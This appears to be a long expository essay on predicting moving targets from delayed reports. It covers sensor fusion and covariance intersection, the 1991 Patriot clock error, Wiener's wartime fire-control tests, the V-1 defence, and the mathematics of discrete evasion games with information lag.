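Combining the reports can make the estimate worse if the target is trying to escape. Suppose the driver brakes as hard as possible immediately after the precise observation. Five seconds later, the carried-forward position is 37.5 metres too far along. The tracker gives it 84% of the weight, so even if the fresh report is exactly right, the combined estimate is 32 metres off, with a stated error of 8 metres. The tracker would have done better with the poor sensor alone. The disagreement between the sensors doesn't reveal the braking either, because 37.5 metres is only 1.7 times the typical difference the tracker expects between them.

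### Age of information

Communications engineers use *age of information* to measure how out of date a receiver's picture is. Yates, Sun and colleagues define it in *Age of Information* as the current time minus the time stamp of the newest report received. The age rises by one second every second until a newer report arrives, then drops to that report's age, so its graph is a sawtooth. If a sensor sends a report every Y seconds and each takes T seconds to arrive, the age runs between T and T + Y and averages T + Y/2. The age at the moment of a decision is the first part of the prediction horizon.

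Sending reports more often helps only until the channel fills up, although the formula suggests that it always helps. Suppose a radio link needs 1 second to carry each report. If the sensor sends one every 2 seconds, the age runs between 1 and 3 seconds. If it sends one every 0.8 seconds, reports reach the link faster than it can carry them, and each one waits 0.2 seconds longer than the one before. After a minute, the newest report delivered is 13 seconds old, and the example vehicle may be 190 metres further on. In real networks the carrying time varies, so queues form even before the link is full. Yates and colleagues point out that keeping a link as busy as possible does not give the freshest picture, and neither does minimising the delay of each report, because a sensor that rarely transmits has no queue but leaves long gaps. Besides adjusting the rate, a sender can drop queued reports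 whenever a newer one is ready.

An observation's age is a good guide to error only if the times of observation are independent of the target's movements. Yates and colleagues give conditions under which, given this independence, the mean squared error increases with age. But a sensor might report only when the target leaves its expected course, in which case a long silence means the prediction still holds. An adversary can create the opposite situation, for example by turning a vehicle only when it is out of sight. Gaps in the reports are then more likely than other periods to contain a turn, and the error grows faster than usual during them.

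A single age can also be misleading when a track combines several sensors. Lin measures age from the latest observation the tracker accepted. In the two-sensor example, the fresh 20-metre report would set the age to zero, although 84% of the estimate's weight comes from a report 5 seconds old. Someone deciding whether to act on the track would need to know the ages of both the newest report and the most heavily weighted one.

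### Matching reports to objects

When more than one object is in view, the tracker must match each report to a track before using it to make a correction, a step called *data association*. Cellina and colleagues compare each report with each track's predicted position and scale the difference by its expected size. They reject matches beyond a limit, then choose the set of matches with the lowest total. Because the limit widens with a track's uncertainty, the tracks with the oldest evidence are the most likely to be matched to a report of something else. A report 30 metres from the prediction is an unlikely match when the expected difference is 6 metres, but a plausible one after 10 seconds without a report, when the expected difference is 21 metres.

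Fadili and colleagues measured the effect of poor matching separately from that of poor sensors. They simulated two imperfect observers by adding errors to the true positions of objects in nuScenes, the driving dataset. A common method matches two reports if their outlines overlap enough. With moderate errors, this method failed to combine the reports, and half of its output was duplicates. A method that allowed for each observer's uncertainty made almost no such mistakes, and its average position error was 0.80 metres with both observers, compared with 1.10 metres for one alone. However, if both observers reported the same false object, the combined output included it too.

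Late reports complicate the matching. Suppose two vehicles pass close together and the tracker records them as driving straight on. A late picture then shows that each turned back the way it came. The tracker has to swap the two tracks, which moves each by the whole distance between the vehicles. Maskell and colleagues give this as a reason why late reports do not always lose value with age. A system that rolls back, as the racing car's does, repeats the matching along with the filtering and can fix the mistake, whereas directly correcting the latest position leaves the earlier matches unchanged.

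### Counting the same evidence twice

Sensor stations often exchange tracks instead of raw measurements because tracks use less bandwidth. Lin notes that a track also carries the sender's matching decisions and prior assumptions. The receiver may already have used some of the evidence behind the track.

Suppose station A estimates a target's position with an error of 10 metres and sends the estimate to station B, which has no observations of its own and passes it on. The estimate returns to A through a third station. If A treats it as an independent sighting, A's stated error falls to 7.1 metres, although the network has no new information. Counting the same estimate a hundred times lowers the stated error to 1 metre. When an independent report then arrives with an error of 10 metres, A gives it only 1% of the weight, so A's estimate barely changes even if the target has moved.

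Labels on the original observations help a receiver recognise repeats. Stations can also send only what their new measurements add, as the single equivalent report that Maskell and colleagues describe. The receiver can treat this report as a fresh measurement. Neither precaution removes all shared error, because two trackers with separate sensors still extrapolate the motion of the same vehicle. If the driver brakes, both place it too far ahead.

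*Covariance intersection*, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997, is a cautious way to combine two estimates when nobody knows how much evidence they share. If the estimates are a and b, with covariances A and B, the combined estimate x and its covariance P are:

- P⁻¹ = ωA⁻¹ + (1 − ω)B⁻¹
- x = P(ωA⁻¹a + (1 − ω)B⁻¹b)

The exponent −1 stands for the inverse, which is large when the uncertainty is small. The usual formula for independent estimates adds the two inverses. Covariance intersection instead takes their weighted average, with a weight ω between 0 and 1 that the tracker chooses to make P as small as possible. Combining an estimate with a copy of itself then leaves its uncertainty unchanged, so the circular exchange between the stations doesn't falsely reduce the uncertainty.

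If A and B do not understate the errors of their estimates, P does not understate the combined error, however the two errors are related. The worst case for position along a line is a pair of errors that always rise and fall together. The standard deviation of the combined error is then P(ω/√A + (1 − ω)/√B). The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the variance is at most P²(ω/A + (1 − ω)/B), which equals P.

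Along a single line, covariance intersection selects the better of the two estimates, so it is more useful when each estimate is good in a different direction. Suppose two radars view a vehicle from directions at right angles, and each has an error of 3 metres along its line of sight and 20 metres across it. The formula for independent estimates gives an error of 3.0 metres in both directions. Covariance intersection gives 4.2 metres, which is larger than necessary if the radars' errors are independent, but it does not understate the error if they are correlated. This guarantee fails if either radar's estimate already understates its own error, which may happen to both at once when a driver brakes hard during the delay.

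### The clock error at Dhahran

Every method for using late reports relies on time stamps. If a sensor's clock is wrong by half a second, it misplaces a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second by 7.5 metres along its path. Li and colleagues assume synchronised clocks with negligible error, and Fadili and colleagues do not model large clock drifts. Such assumptions are easy to make because a clock error can stay harmless for a long time.

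On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency, traced the failure to timekeeping in the battery's computer.

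After the Patriot's radar first detected a possible Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The system then processed only the echoes from the range gate, a limited region around that point, and confirmed the object as a Scud if it appeared there. The prediction is ordinary extrapolation over a very short time, and it needs an accurate measure of that time.

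The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculates that this made every converted time too small by about one part in a million. The error should still have been harmless, because the prediction depends on the time between two radar pulses, and two equally wrong times almost cancel when one is subtracted from the other. But programmers had modified the software to handle fast ballistic missiles and had added a more accurate conversion. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, and they did not insert it in all of them. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, as if it were combining two sensors whose clocks disagreed. The disagreement grew for as long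 as the computer ran, as GAO's figures show:

| Time running | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 hours | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 hours | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 48 hours | 0.1648 s | 330 m |
| 100 hours | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

After about 20 hours of running, the gate had shifted by half its size, enough for the Patriot to lose its target. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. A shift of 687 metres corresponds to a Scud speed of about 2 kilometres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the shift would be about 575 metres, still about four times the shift at which the system lost its target.

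The designers had expected the Patriot to defend against slower aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, and to move every few hours. In Saudi Arabia, batteries stayed in place and ran continuously. US commanders did not attach data recorders because they feared the recorders would shut the system down, but the Israelis did. On 11 February, the office in charge of the Patriot received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after 8 hours. Officials could have worked out the 20-hour limit from this by simple proportion, but they did not, because they assumed that nobody ran the system for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February. According to GAO, they also sent users a message on 21 February warning about "very long run times", without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer would have reset its clock to zero and taken 60 to 90 seconds.

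The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. It arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, according to Army documents reported in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991). The two dates are consistent if the software took two days to reach the base. The newspaper reported that operators in the field received no alert, which conflicts with GAO's account of the message. In either case, the crew had no figure for how many hours were too many.

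The Army's investigators considered the clock error the most likely explanation but thought the exact cause would never be certain. Even a correct track might not have saved the barracks. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriot missiles could hit Scuds at all. The Patriot office later ran an endurance test to check for other faults that appear only after long use.

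## Norbert Wiener's wartime test of statistical prediction

The Patriot's computer only had to predict from one radar detection to the next. Anti-aircraft gunners in the Second World War had to predict much further ahead, because a shell could take 20 seconds to reach a high-flying bomber. The machines that told them where to aim assumed that the bomber would fly straight on. Between 1940 and 1943, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried to improve these predictions by using statistics on how aircraft fly. *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* (Wiener, 1942) reported the results to the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), the US government body that paid for the work. On two recorded flights, the statistical method did no better overall than predicting a straight path.

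### Predicting from autocorrelation

Wiener began with an electrical circuit meant to predict its input a fixed time ahead. He simulated it on a mechanical computer, using paths made of straight segments. Circuits that predicted the straight parts well overshot enormously at the corners, while more stable circuits predicted poorly. Designers of Kalman filters later faced a similar compromise between responsiveness and smoothness. To find the best compromise, Wiener chose to measure error by the mean square error, the average squared distance between the predicted and actual positions.

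He treated a flight as a list of positions one second apart. If d(t) is the movement during the second that ends at time t, the *autocorrelation* of the movements at a lag of n seconds is the average product of two movements n seconds apart:

aₙ = average of d(t) × d(t + n)

If an aircraft flies straight at constant speed, the autocorrelation is the same at every lag. If it weaves every 20 seconds, its sideways movements have a negative autocorrelation at a lag of 10 seconds, because a movement to the left usually comes 10 seconds before one to the right. If it wanders without a pattern, the autocorrelation quickly falls to nearly zero as the lag increases.

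Wiener's prediction for 20 seconds ahead is the present position plus a weighted sum of the last ten movements:

x(t + 20) = x(t) + w₀d(t) + w₁d(t − 1) + … + w₉d(t − 9)

The weights with the least mean square error satisfy ten equations, one for each m from 0 to 9:

w₀a₍ₘ₎ + w₁a₍ₘ₋₁₎ + … + w₉a₍ₘ₋₉₎ = a₍ₘ₊₁₎ + a₍ₘ₊₂₎ + … + a₍ₘ₊₂₀₎

A negative lag counts as the positive lag of the same size. The right-hand side measures how strongly the movement m seconds ago is related to the total movement over the next 20 seconds. The left-hand side accounts for the relations among the past movements, so the prediction doesn't count the same evidence twice.

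Suppose the autocorrelation falls by 10% with each second of lag. The equations then give w₀ = 7.9 and zero for all the other weights. If a vehicle is drifting sideways at 10 yards per second, the method predicts that it will drift another 79 yards in 20 seconds, whereas extrapolating in a straight line gives 200 yards. The statistical method predicts less movement because drifts of this kind tend to die out.

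The straight-line method in the test, called the memory-point method, drew a line from the aircraft's position 10 seconds ago to its current position and extended it by twice its length. This is Wiener's formula with all ten weights set to 2 instead of fitted to real flight, as Wiener's were.

Fitted weights are useful only if the statistics stay much the same within each flight and from one flight to the next. Wiener wrote that whether they do is "a question of fact". He also acknowledged that the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had developed an essentially similar method somewhat earlier.

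### Why the smallest average error may not give the most hits

Wiener would have preferred to maximise the number of effective hits, but he could not make the mathematics manageable, so he minimised the mean square error instead and acknowledged the faults of that measure. He counted any burst within 40 yards of the aircraft as a hit. He considered a shell that burst 100 yards away as useless as one that burst a mile away, but the mile-wide miss adds far more to the mean square error. Reducing an error from 20 yards to 15 also improves the mean square error without adding a hit. The NDRC added a note calling his remark about 100 yards somewhat too strong, since shells could do damage at greater distances than he assumed.

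The difference matters most when a target may do one of two things, like the vehicle that went out of sight just before a fork in the road. If the target is equally likely to end up at either of two points 200 yards apart, aiming at the midpoint gives the least mean square error but always misses by 100 yards. Aiming at one of the points doubles the mean square error but hits half the time.

### The laboratory predictor

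Before he and Wiener had recordings of real flights, Bigelow built a machine that produced similar tracks. Clockwork moved a light across a wall while a person tried to follow it with a second light. The person's control set the second light's speed rather than its position, and Bigelow designed it to give the hand a false feel of the movement, so nobody could follow accurately. A circuit then predicted the person's movements from the autocorrelation of earlier runs.

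The circuit impressed visitors from the NDRC in July 1942. A diary entry from that day describes its behaviour when predicting one second ahead as "positively uncanny". The historian Peter Galison reproduced the entry in a 1994 article, and a reader copied it to the annotation site Hypothesis (2022). But the circuit could predict no more than two seconds ahead. Warren Weaver, who ran the NDRC's work on aiming guns, wondered whether he had seen "a useful miracle or a useless miracle", according to *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, a history of control engineering (Mindell, 1996).

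To move 40 yards off a predicted course in 2 seconds, a target has to accelerate at about 18 metres per second squared, nearly twice the acceleration of gravity. Over 20 seconds, 0.18 metres per second squared is enough, because displacement grows with the square of the time, and an aircraft can drift that much without its pilot intending to turn.

### The test on two recorded flights

That summer the NDRC asked Wiener and Bigelow to find out, before anyone built a predictor, how aircraft really fly. They toured military sites, and the Army's Anti-Aircraft Board at Camp Davis in North Carolina gave them recordings of two flights, numbered 303 and 304. Wiener calculated the weights from flight 303 and applied them to both flights, so flight 304 was a fair test on new data. In January 1943 he sent Weaver a second set of results. The table gives the number of predictions within 40 yards of the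 aircraft.

| Report | Method | Flight 303 | Flight 304 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1942 | Statistical, fitted to flight 303 | 43 | 48 |
| December 1942 | Straight line from 10 seconds back | 41 | 53 |
| January 1943 | Statistical correction, fitted to both flights | 23 | 49 |
| January 1943 | Straight line from 10 seconds back | 22 | 55 |
| January 1943 | Straight line from the first point of the flight | 6 | 35 |

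On flight 303, the statistical method had a smaller mean square error in December and came closer to the aircraft in 90 of 134 predictions. But it scored only two more hits, and each method missed about two thirds of the time. On flight 304, the statistical method's mean square error was still slightly smaller, but it scored five fewer hits and was less accurate 57% of the time. These results justified Wiener's doubts about using mean square error as his measure.

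The January method started from a straight-line prediction and used statistics to correct its sideways error. It drew on data from both flights and was no longer limited to 10 seconds of past data. Even so, it gained one hit on flight 303 and lost six on flight 304. Wiener found it easy to design a statistical method that did slightly better on either flight alone, but none did better on both. This would be expected if the weights reflected peculiarities of a single flight.

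The differences between the leading methods are too small to show which is better. Predictions made a second apart use mostly the same data, so one lucky stretch can add several hits. The December and January counts also aren't comparable. The straight line from 10 seconds back scored 41 on flight 303 in one report and 22 in the other, and Wiener doesn't explain the change. The figures rule out a large advantage for the statistical method on these flights, and only a large advantage would have justified building new equipment in wartime.

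### What Wiener thought went wrong

Wiener considered three explanations: poor tracking, the use of only 10 seconds of past data, and the aircraft's chance to change its flight pattern, "whether voluntary or involuntary", during the 20 seconds of the shell's flight. He was convinced that the third was the main cause. His evidence was that the two methods gave generally similar curves, which differed mostly in their slow swings.

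Removing the limit on past data did not improve the January results, so a shortage of past data is an unlikely explanation. Wiener also reported that using 6 or 20 seconds of past data instead of 10 would make little difference to the straight-line method.

Poor tracking is harder to dismiss as a cause. The straight-line method multiplies the present position by three and subtracts twice the earlier one, so if the errors in the two positions are unrelated, a typical tracking error of 10 yards becomes a prediction error of 36 yards. In December, Wiener planned to repeat the test with leads between 0 and 35 seconds and to study the effect of better tracking. Those experiments could have separated the causes, but the January letter doesn't include their results. His diagnosis is plausible, since a small acceleration is enough to cause a miss, but he did not prove it.

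Both flights also involved similar aircraft under similar conditions. The trackers measured only angles, on the assumption that the aircraft stayed at a constant height, so any climb or descent appeared in the data as a false sideways or forward movement. Wiener thought a proper design would need records of tens and probably hundreds of flights. He recommended such a study for the armed services' long-term programme, but doubted that it could produce much in time for the war.

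Weaver had asked Wiener separately about deliberate evasion. Wiener replied that the path of an evading aircraft at 10,000 feet or more curved too much during the shell's flight for prediction to be worthwhile. Against aircraft at short range, he thought simple aiming devices and "a simply overwhelming weight of metal" would probably work better than mathematics. He based this judgement on his study of flight and talks with officers. The hit counts don't test it, because the report was mainly about aircraft flying roughly straight and level. If anything, they make successful prediction of evasion seem less likely, since the statistical method had little success even with pilots who had no shells to avoid.

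The NDRC's foreword to the report also argued that if guns became deadly against aircraft flying straight, enemy pilots would stop flying straight, and the problem the engineers had solved would no longer matter much. The NDRC ended Wiener's project in January 1943. According to Mindell, Bigelow had already concluded that the method had no practical application to aiming guns at that time.

### The flying bombs of 1944

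Anti-aircraft guns had much more success against a target that could not evade. In June 1944 Germany began launching V-1s, which were pilotless flying bombs, at London. An automatic control system held them on a straight, level course at about 380 miles per hour. The American M-9, an electrical computer for aiming guns, assumed that its target would stay at a constant height, and its makers had not included the latest work on curved flight. Mindell writes that the M-9 worked best against aircraft flying straight and level, and that bomber crews quickly learned not to fly that way.

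*The Flying-Bomb Offensive*, an appendix to a British history of the country's defence, gives the number of V-1s that the defences observed and the number that guns destroyed, rounded here to whole bombs:

| Period | Observed | Destroyed by guns | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 15 July 1944 | 2,934 | 261 | 9% |
| 16 July to 5 September 1944 | 3,791 | 1,199 | 32% |
| 16 September 1944 to 14 January 1945 | 638 | 332 | 52% |
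| 3 to 29 March 1945 | 125 | 87 | 70% |

Mindell gives somewhat different totals for the summer, 343 up to 17 July and 1,286 from then until the end of August, but they show the same rise.

The V-1 flew just as straight in June, so its straight course cannot explain this improvement. The early results were poor partly because of the height at which it flew. Hill (1948), the air marshal in charge of the defence, explains in his official dispatch, *Air Operations by Air Defence of Great Britain and Fighter Command* (The London Gazette), that planners had expected the bombs at 6,000 or 7,000 feet. They came over at 2,000 to 3,000, the height that made the gunners' task hardest. Hill also reports that fighters did much better than the guns in good weather.

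In mid-July the commanders moved the guns from south of London to the coast, where gunners could fire over the sea without holding back for friendly fighters. American engineers travelled between batteries to adjust the equipment and train the crews. The SCR-584 radar tracked each bomb automatically and sent its position to the M-9. The shells carried proximity fuses, miniature radars that detonated the shell when they detected a target nearby. With older fuses, gunners had to predict both where and when the shell would reach the bomb, and a timing error could waste a well-aimed shot.

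These changes overlapped, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Better radar reduced the tracking error, and the fuse let shells work despite some of the error that remained. Neither could have predicted which way a pilot would turn while the shell was in the air, but gunners didn't need that prediction against the V-1, which had no pilot.

### Galison's reading of the enemy

Wiener later founded *cybernetics*, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), Galison traces the field to the enemy Wiener imagined while working on the predictor, a cold-blooded, mechanised opponent whose moves a machine could learn to predict. Galison contrasts this enemy with two others of the same war, the Japanese soldier whom Allied propaganda described as subhuman and the anonymous city-dweller far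 below a bomber. From the ground, the pilot and the aircraft formed a single system, because an observer could not tell whether the pilot, the design or the wind caused a rocking motion. In Galison's account, Wiener then described the Allied gunner in the same way, and eventually human intention in general.

There is good evidence for part of this. The passages on Hypothesis include a statement from the project that a pilot "behaves like a servo-mechanism", a device that keeps correcting its own errors. Bigelow's experiment with the two lights put a person in the pilot's place and treated the result as a signal. The final report also fits Galison's point that pilot and machine merged, since its formula uses only positions and Wiener counts voluntary and involuntary changes of course together.

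The report fits less well with Galison's claim that the predictor began each time with no data and learned the habits of one particular pilot. That description resembles the laboratory work, in which one person's movements were a poor guide to another's. But in the December test, Wiener calculated the weights from flight 303 and applied them unchanged to flight 304. He wrote that a prediction method must transfer to flights other than the one used to design it. Galison's 1994 article also says Wiener was convinced that "the enemy's capacity to maneuver" would defeat the predictor. Wiener did write of the enemy plane, but he included involuntary changes of course, and his evidence came from two American test flights.

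Mindell objects more broadly to histories that centre on Wiener. Engineers were already describing their own side's operators as parts of a control system. In May 1941 Harold Hazen, an MIT engineer, urged Weaver to study "the human being as a servo" after visiting the Army's anti-aircraft researchers. He was thinking of American gun crews, so engineers could see people this way without first imagining a mechanical enemy. Galison may still be right about how Wiener himself came to the idea.

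In his later writing, Wiener distinguished two kinds of opponent. The "Augustinian devil", like nature, is hard to understand but cannot change its methods, while the "Manichean devil" bluffs and changes its strategy to win. Galison's article describes the enemy pilot as at home in a world of "strategy, tactics, and maneuver", which suggests the Manichean kind. But a formula with weights taken from past flights can work only against the Augustinian kind, and Wiener advised against trying to predict a pilot who was deliberately evading. Working out how often such a pilot should turn and where the gunners should aim is a problem in game theory.

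## Evasion games in which the observer sees only the past

In the early 1950s, Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, reduced the problem of aiming at an evading target to a game between a bomber and a battleship.

Washburn (2020), in *More on Emission Games*, believes that work on these games was inspired by an attack on the Japanese aircraft carrier Hiryu at the Battle of Midway in 1942. American B-17s bombed the carrier from 20,000 feet, and every bomb missed. A bomb takes about a minute to fall that far, and a carrier can manoeuvre a good deal in that time. The problem arose again during the Cold War, when the United States considered keeping nuclear missiles on vehicles moving around the south-western desert. A Soviet missile would have taken about half an hour to reach them.

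### The bomber and the battleship

In the simplified game of *The Problem of Aiming and Evasion* (Isaacs, 1955), a ship on a long row of points must move one point left or right every turn. A bomber has one bomb and perfect aim, and its crew can watch the ship for as long as they like before choosing a point to bomb. The captain knows the bomber is there but learns about the bomb only when it lands.

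The *information lag* is the number of the opponent's latest moves that a player cannot yet see. With a lag of two, the bomber's crew must predict where the ship will be two moves after its last known position. The lag is therefore the prediction horizon counted in moves, whether the delay comes from an old picture, a slow decision or the time the bomb takes to fall.

If the captain followed a fixed plan, the crew could work it out and exploit it, and the captain could do the same to the crew. Both sides therefore need a *mixed strategy*, a rule that chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. The *value* of the game, here the probability of a hit, is the result that each side can guarantee, or come as close to as it likes, whatever the other does.

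With a lag of one, the captain should toss a coin for every move. If he ever went left with probability 0.6, the crew could wait for that moment, bomb the point on the left and hit with probability 0.6. The crew should also toss a coin to choose between the two points. The value of the game, which is the probability of a hit when both sides play optimally, is 1/2.

### A lag of two moves

After two moves the ship is two steps to the left, two steps to the right, or back where it started. The captain would like each position to have probability 1/3. He can arrange this once by stepping left or right with equal probability, then continuing in the same direction with probability 2/3.

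But the crew can drop the bomb at any time, so the captain would have to keep the three probabilities equal after every move. Suppose he first moves left. To make the next three possible positions equally likely, he must go right on the third move if he goes right on the second. A crew that sees him turn right then knows his next move and has only two points to choose between. Isaacs describes this as a compromise between the present and the future, because making the positions equally likely now makes the captain predictable later.

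A less ambitious rule works better. The captain repeats his last direction with probability p and turns with probability 1 − p. If his last visible step was to the right, the probabilities two moves later are:

- two steps to the right: p², because he has to continue twice
- the same point: p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 − p, because he can continue and then turn, or turn twice
- two steps to the left: p(1 − p), because he has to turn and then continue

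The last of these is never the largest. Raising p makes the first more likely and the second less likely, so the largest probability is smallest when p² = 1 − p, which gives p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. The first two points then each have a probability of 0.382, and the third has 0.236. The crew cannot hit this ship with a probability above 0.382, however long they watch and whatever moment they choose.

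Tossing a coin for every move makes the ship easier to hit. Two of the four equally likely pairs of moves, left–right and right–left, bring the ship back to the same point, so the crew can bomb its present position and hit half the time. If the captain hardly ever turns, the crew can extrapolate his course instead.

### Why the crew should be patient

The captain's rule shows that the value is no higher than 0.382. Proving that the crew can get that much is harder. Lester Dubins did so in 1953, and Isaacs and his colleague Samuel Karlin independently found another proof. Neither proof included explicit instructions for the crew, but *On Discrete Evasion Games with a Two-Move Information Lag* (Ferguson, 1967) provides them.

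Suppose the crew want to guarantee a hit probability of 0.36. Ferguson's formulas give the following plan, where A is the ship's position at the start of a round and B is the point it steps to next:

1. With probability 0.18, bomb A at once.
2. With probability 0.46, wait for the step to B, then choose equally between bombing B and bombing the point two steps beyond it.
3. With the remaining probability of 0.36, wait for another move. If the ship has returned to A, choose equally between A and the point two steps beyond it on the far side from B. If it has gone on past B, start a new round from its new position.

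If the captain goes on past B, he has to move either to the point two beyond B or back to B, and the crew may bomb either point in the second step. If he returns to A, he risks the bomb from the first step and then a bomb from the second or third. Whichever route he takes, the crew has at least a 0.36 probability of hitting him.

To guarantee a higher probability of a hit, the crew must be willing to wait longer. For a guarantee of 0.38, a round can include six chances to drop the bomb instead of three, and the probability of using the first chance falls from 0.18 to 0.03. For 0.3819, a round can include thirteen chances. To guarantee the value itself, the crew would have to reduce the probability of dropping the bomb at each chance to zero, and they would then never hit anything. Washburn (1971) explains in *An Introduction to Evasion Games* that the crew can always do better by waiting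 a little longer, but not by waiting for ever. They therefore have no optimal strategy, although they can guarantee a probability as close to the value as they like.

Waiting helps the crew because a captain who varies his rule will sooner or later give one position a probability above 0.382, and the crew can choose that moment.

### Other networks and longer lags

Ferguson also solved the two-move game on some networks with more routes. On a hexagonal grid, where three lines meet at every point, the captain should return to the point he has just left with probability 0.172 and take each of the other two routes with probability 0.414. The value of the game is 0.172. The ship can reach seven points in two moves, so the value would be 0.143 if all seven were equally likely.

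The solution depends on few routes leading to the same place. It doesn't cover a square grid, where a ship can reach the opposite corner of a square by two routes, and it doesn't allow the ship to stand still. Ferguson listed both cases as unsolved, along with a lag of three moves on the original row of points.

He showed that the value of the three-move game lies between 0.284 and 0.294. The upper bound comes from a strategy in which the captain continues in the same direction with probability 0.634 if his last two moves were in the same direction, and 0.732 if he has just turned.

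The captain can do better by remembering more than those two moves, even though the crew already know all the earlier ones. Goodson (1983), in *Near-optimal Finite Solutions to the Three and Four Step Discrete Evasion Games*, reports a rule by Joseph Bram in which the captain counts his moves since the last turn. He continues straight with probability 0.693 immediately after a turn, 0.625 after one straight move and 0.668 after two, and the probability then settles near 0.661. This narrowed the range to between 0.28423 and 0.28903. Goodson's own rule needs only five probabilities and limits the crew to 0.28910.

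*The discrete evasion game with three‐move lag* (Lee and Lee, 1990) lowered the upper limit further with a rule that has 400 conditional probabilities. In 2020 Washburn still described the game as unsolved but well approximated. The remaining question is mainly mathematical, since Bram's limits already determine the crew's best guarantee to within half a percentage point.

The table compares the game's value with two simpler figures. The equal share is the probability of a hit if the ship could make every reachable point equally likely. The last column is the crew's best chance of a hit against a captain who decides every move by tossing a coin.

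| Lag | Reachable points | Equal share | Value of the game | Against coin-tossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 moves | 3 | 0.333 | 0.382 | 0.500 |
| 3 moves | 4 | 0.250 | 0.284 to 0.289 | 0.375 |
| 4 moves | 5 | 0.200 | at most 0.2374 | 0.375 |

The captain should turn less often as the lag grows. If he always turns with the same probability, the best value is 1/2 for a lag of one, 0.38 for two, 0.33 for three and 0.30 for four. With a long lag, frequent turns cancel out and leave the ship close to where it started.

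Coin-tossing becomes a much worse choice at long lags. After 100 moves the ship could be at any of 101 points, but a coin-tossing captain will be back at his starting point with probability 0.08, eight times what it would be if all the points were equally likely. The crew's best chance against him falls in proportion to one over the square root of the lag. Benjamini, Pemantle and Peres (1997), in *Unpredictable Paths and Percolation*, constructed paths for which it falls almost in proportion to one over the lag itself. They built each path from a branching tree in which most branches inherit their parent's direction and the rest choose afresh, which produces both short and long trends. Hoffman (1998), in *Unpredictable Nearest Neighbor Processes*, proved that no path can keep the crew's best chance below a fixed multiple of log(n)/n at every lag n. Even so, against a very good evader, doubling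 a long lag almost halves the observer's chance.

### The value as a limit on prediction

The captain would be no worse off if he published his rule for the two-move game. After any history of moves, the rule gives the three possible positions probabilities of 0.382, 0.382 and 0.236. A crew with years of recordings and unlimited computing power would face the same three probabilities as a crew that had seen only the last move. This limit on prediction comes from the captain's random choices, so it applies whether the crew use a straight line, a Kalman filter or a neural network.

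More data or computation therefore cannot raise an observer's guarantee above the value of the game. They can still help an observer who is doing worse than the value or whose opponent evades badly. To exceed the value against optimal evasion, the observer has to change the game, most obviously by shortening the lag. Cutting the lag from two moves to one raises the value from 0.382 to 0.5, and removing it makes a hit certain.

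*On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) uses a related idea from forecasting for processes that have no opponent. The *entropy rate* is the uncertainty that remains about each new observation when the whole past is known. Before the crew see anything, the ship's next step is equally likely to be left or right, which is one bit of uncertainty. Knowing every earlier move reduces this only to 0.96 bits.

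The comparison also shows that a captain's position can be easier to predict even when his individual moves are harder to predict. A captain who chooses each move by tossing a coin has the highest possible entropy rate, one bit per move, but is easier to hit when the lag is two, because different sequences of moves end at the same point.

### Limited observation and repeated attempts

The value of 0.382 assumes that the crew can watch the ship indefinitely. If they get only one glimpse and don't know where the ship started, they cannot tell which way it last moved. The captain can then make all three positions equally likely by turning one time in three, which limits the crew's chance of a hit to 0.333. In this game, unlimited watching raises that chance by only about five percentage points over a single look.

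Watching can help the observer more in other games. Washburn discusses one in which a sender emits a stream of symbols and an observer must choose a moment to predict that a particular string will not come next. If the string is a 1 followed by three 0s, the sender can win with probability 0.25 against an observer who sees nothing, but only 0.105 against one who has watched the earlier symbols. The ratio of these two probabilities approaches 2.7 for long strings. The observer gains by choosing a good moment, and the value of the game already includes that gain.

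A deadline reduces this advantage. If the crew must drop the bomb at a moment the captain knows, he can make the three positions equally likely then, so the value is 0.333. Isaacs showed that the value rises towards 0.382 as the number of permitted moments grows, and that with a deadline the crew do have an optimal strategy. *On solution of some multistage game with a lag* (Morozov, 2017) gives a method for solving the version with a deadline.

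*A Pursuit-Evasion Differential Game with Strategic Information Acquisition* (2021) examines a chase in which the pursuer incurs a penalty for each observation. An evader that is less manoeuvrable than the pursuer can still escape if it is stealthy enough to make that penalty high.

The assumption that the crew get only one attempt matters much more. Suppose they have five bombs and see where each one lands before they drop the next. The captain's rule keeps each bomb's chance of hitting to 0.382, but the probability that all five miss is 0.618⁵, or about 0.09, so the crew can come close to a 91% chance of at least one hit. A low chance of a hit on each attempt gives the ship little protection in a long encounter, unless it can leave or each miss puts the crew at a disadvantage.

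If the crew can drop two bombs at once, they could cover both of the captain's most likely positions, so he needs to make the least likely position as probable as he can. Washburn calculated that, among rules that depend only on the last move, the best is to turn at random half the time. The crew then hit with probability 0.75. The same rule is a mistake against one bomb, so a captain who misjudges how many bombs the crew can drop may evade in the wrong way.

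### How well people randomise

The captain also has to choose each move at random with the right probabilities, which people do badly without help. In laboratory experiments going back many decades, people who try to invent a sequence of coin tosses usually switch between heads and tails too often. They seem to feel that a run of four heads doesn't look random, so they break it up.

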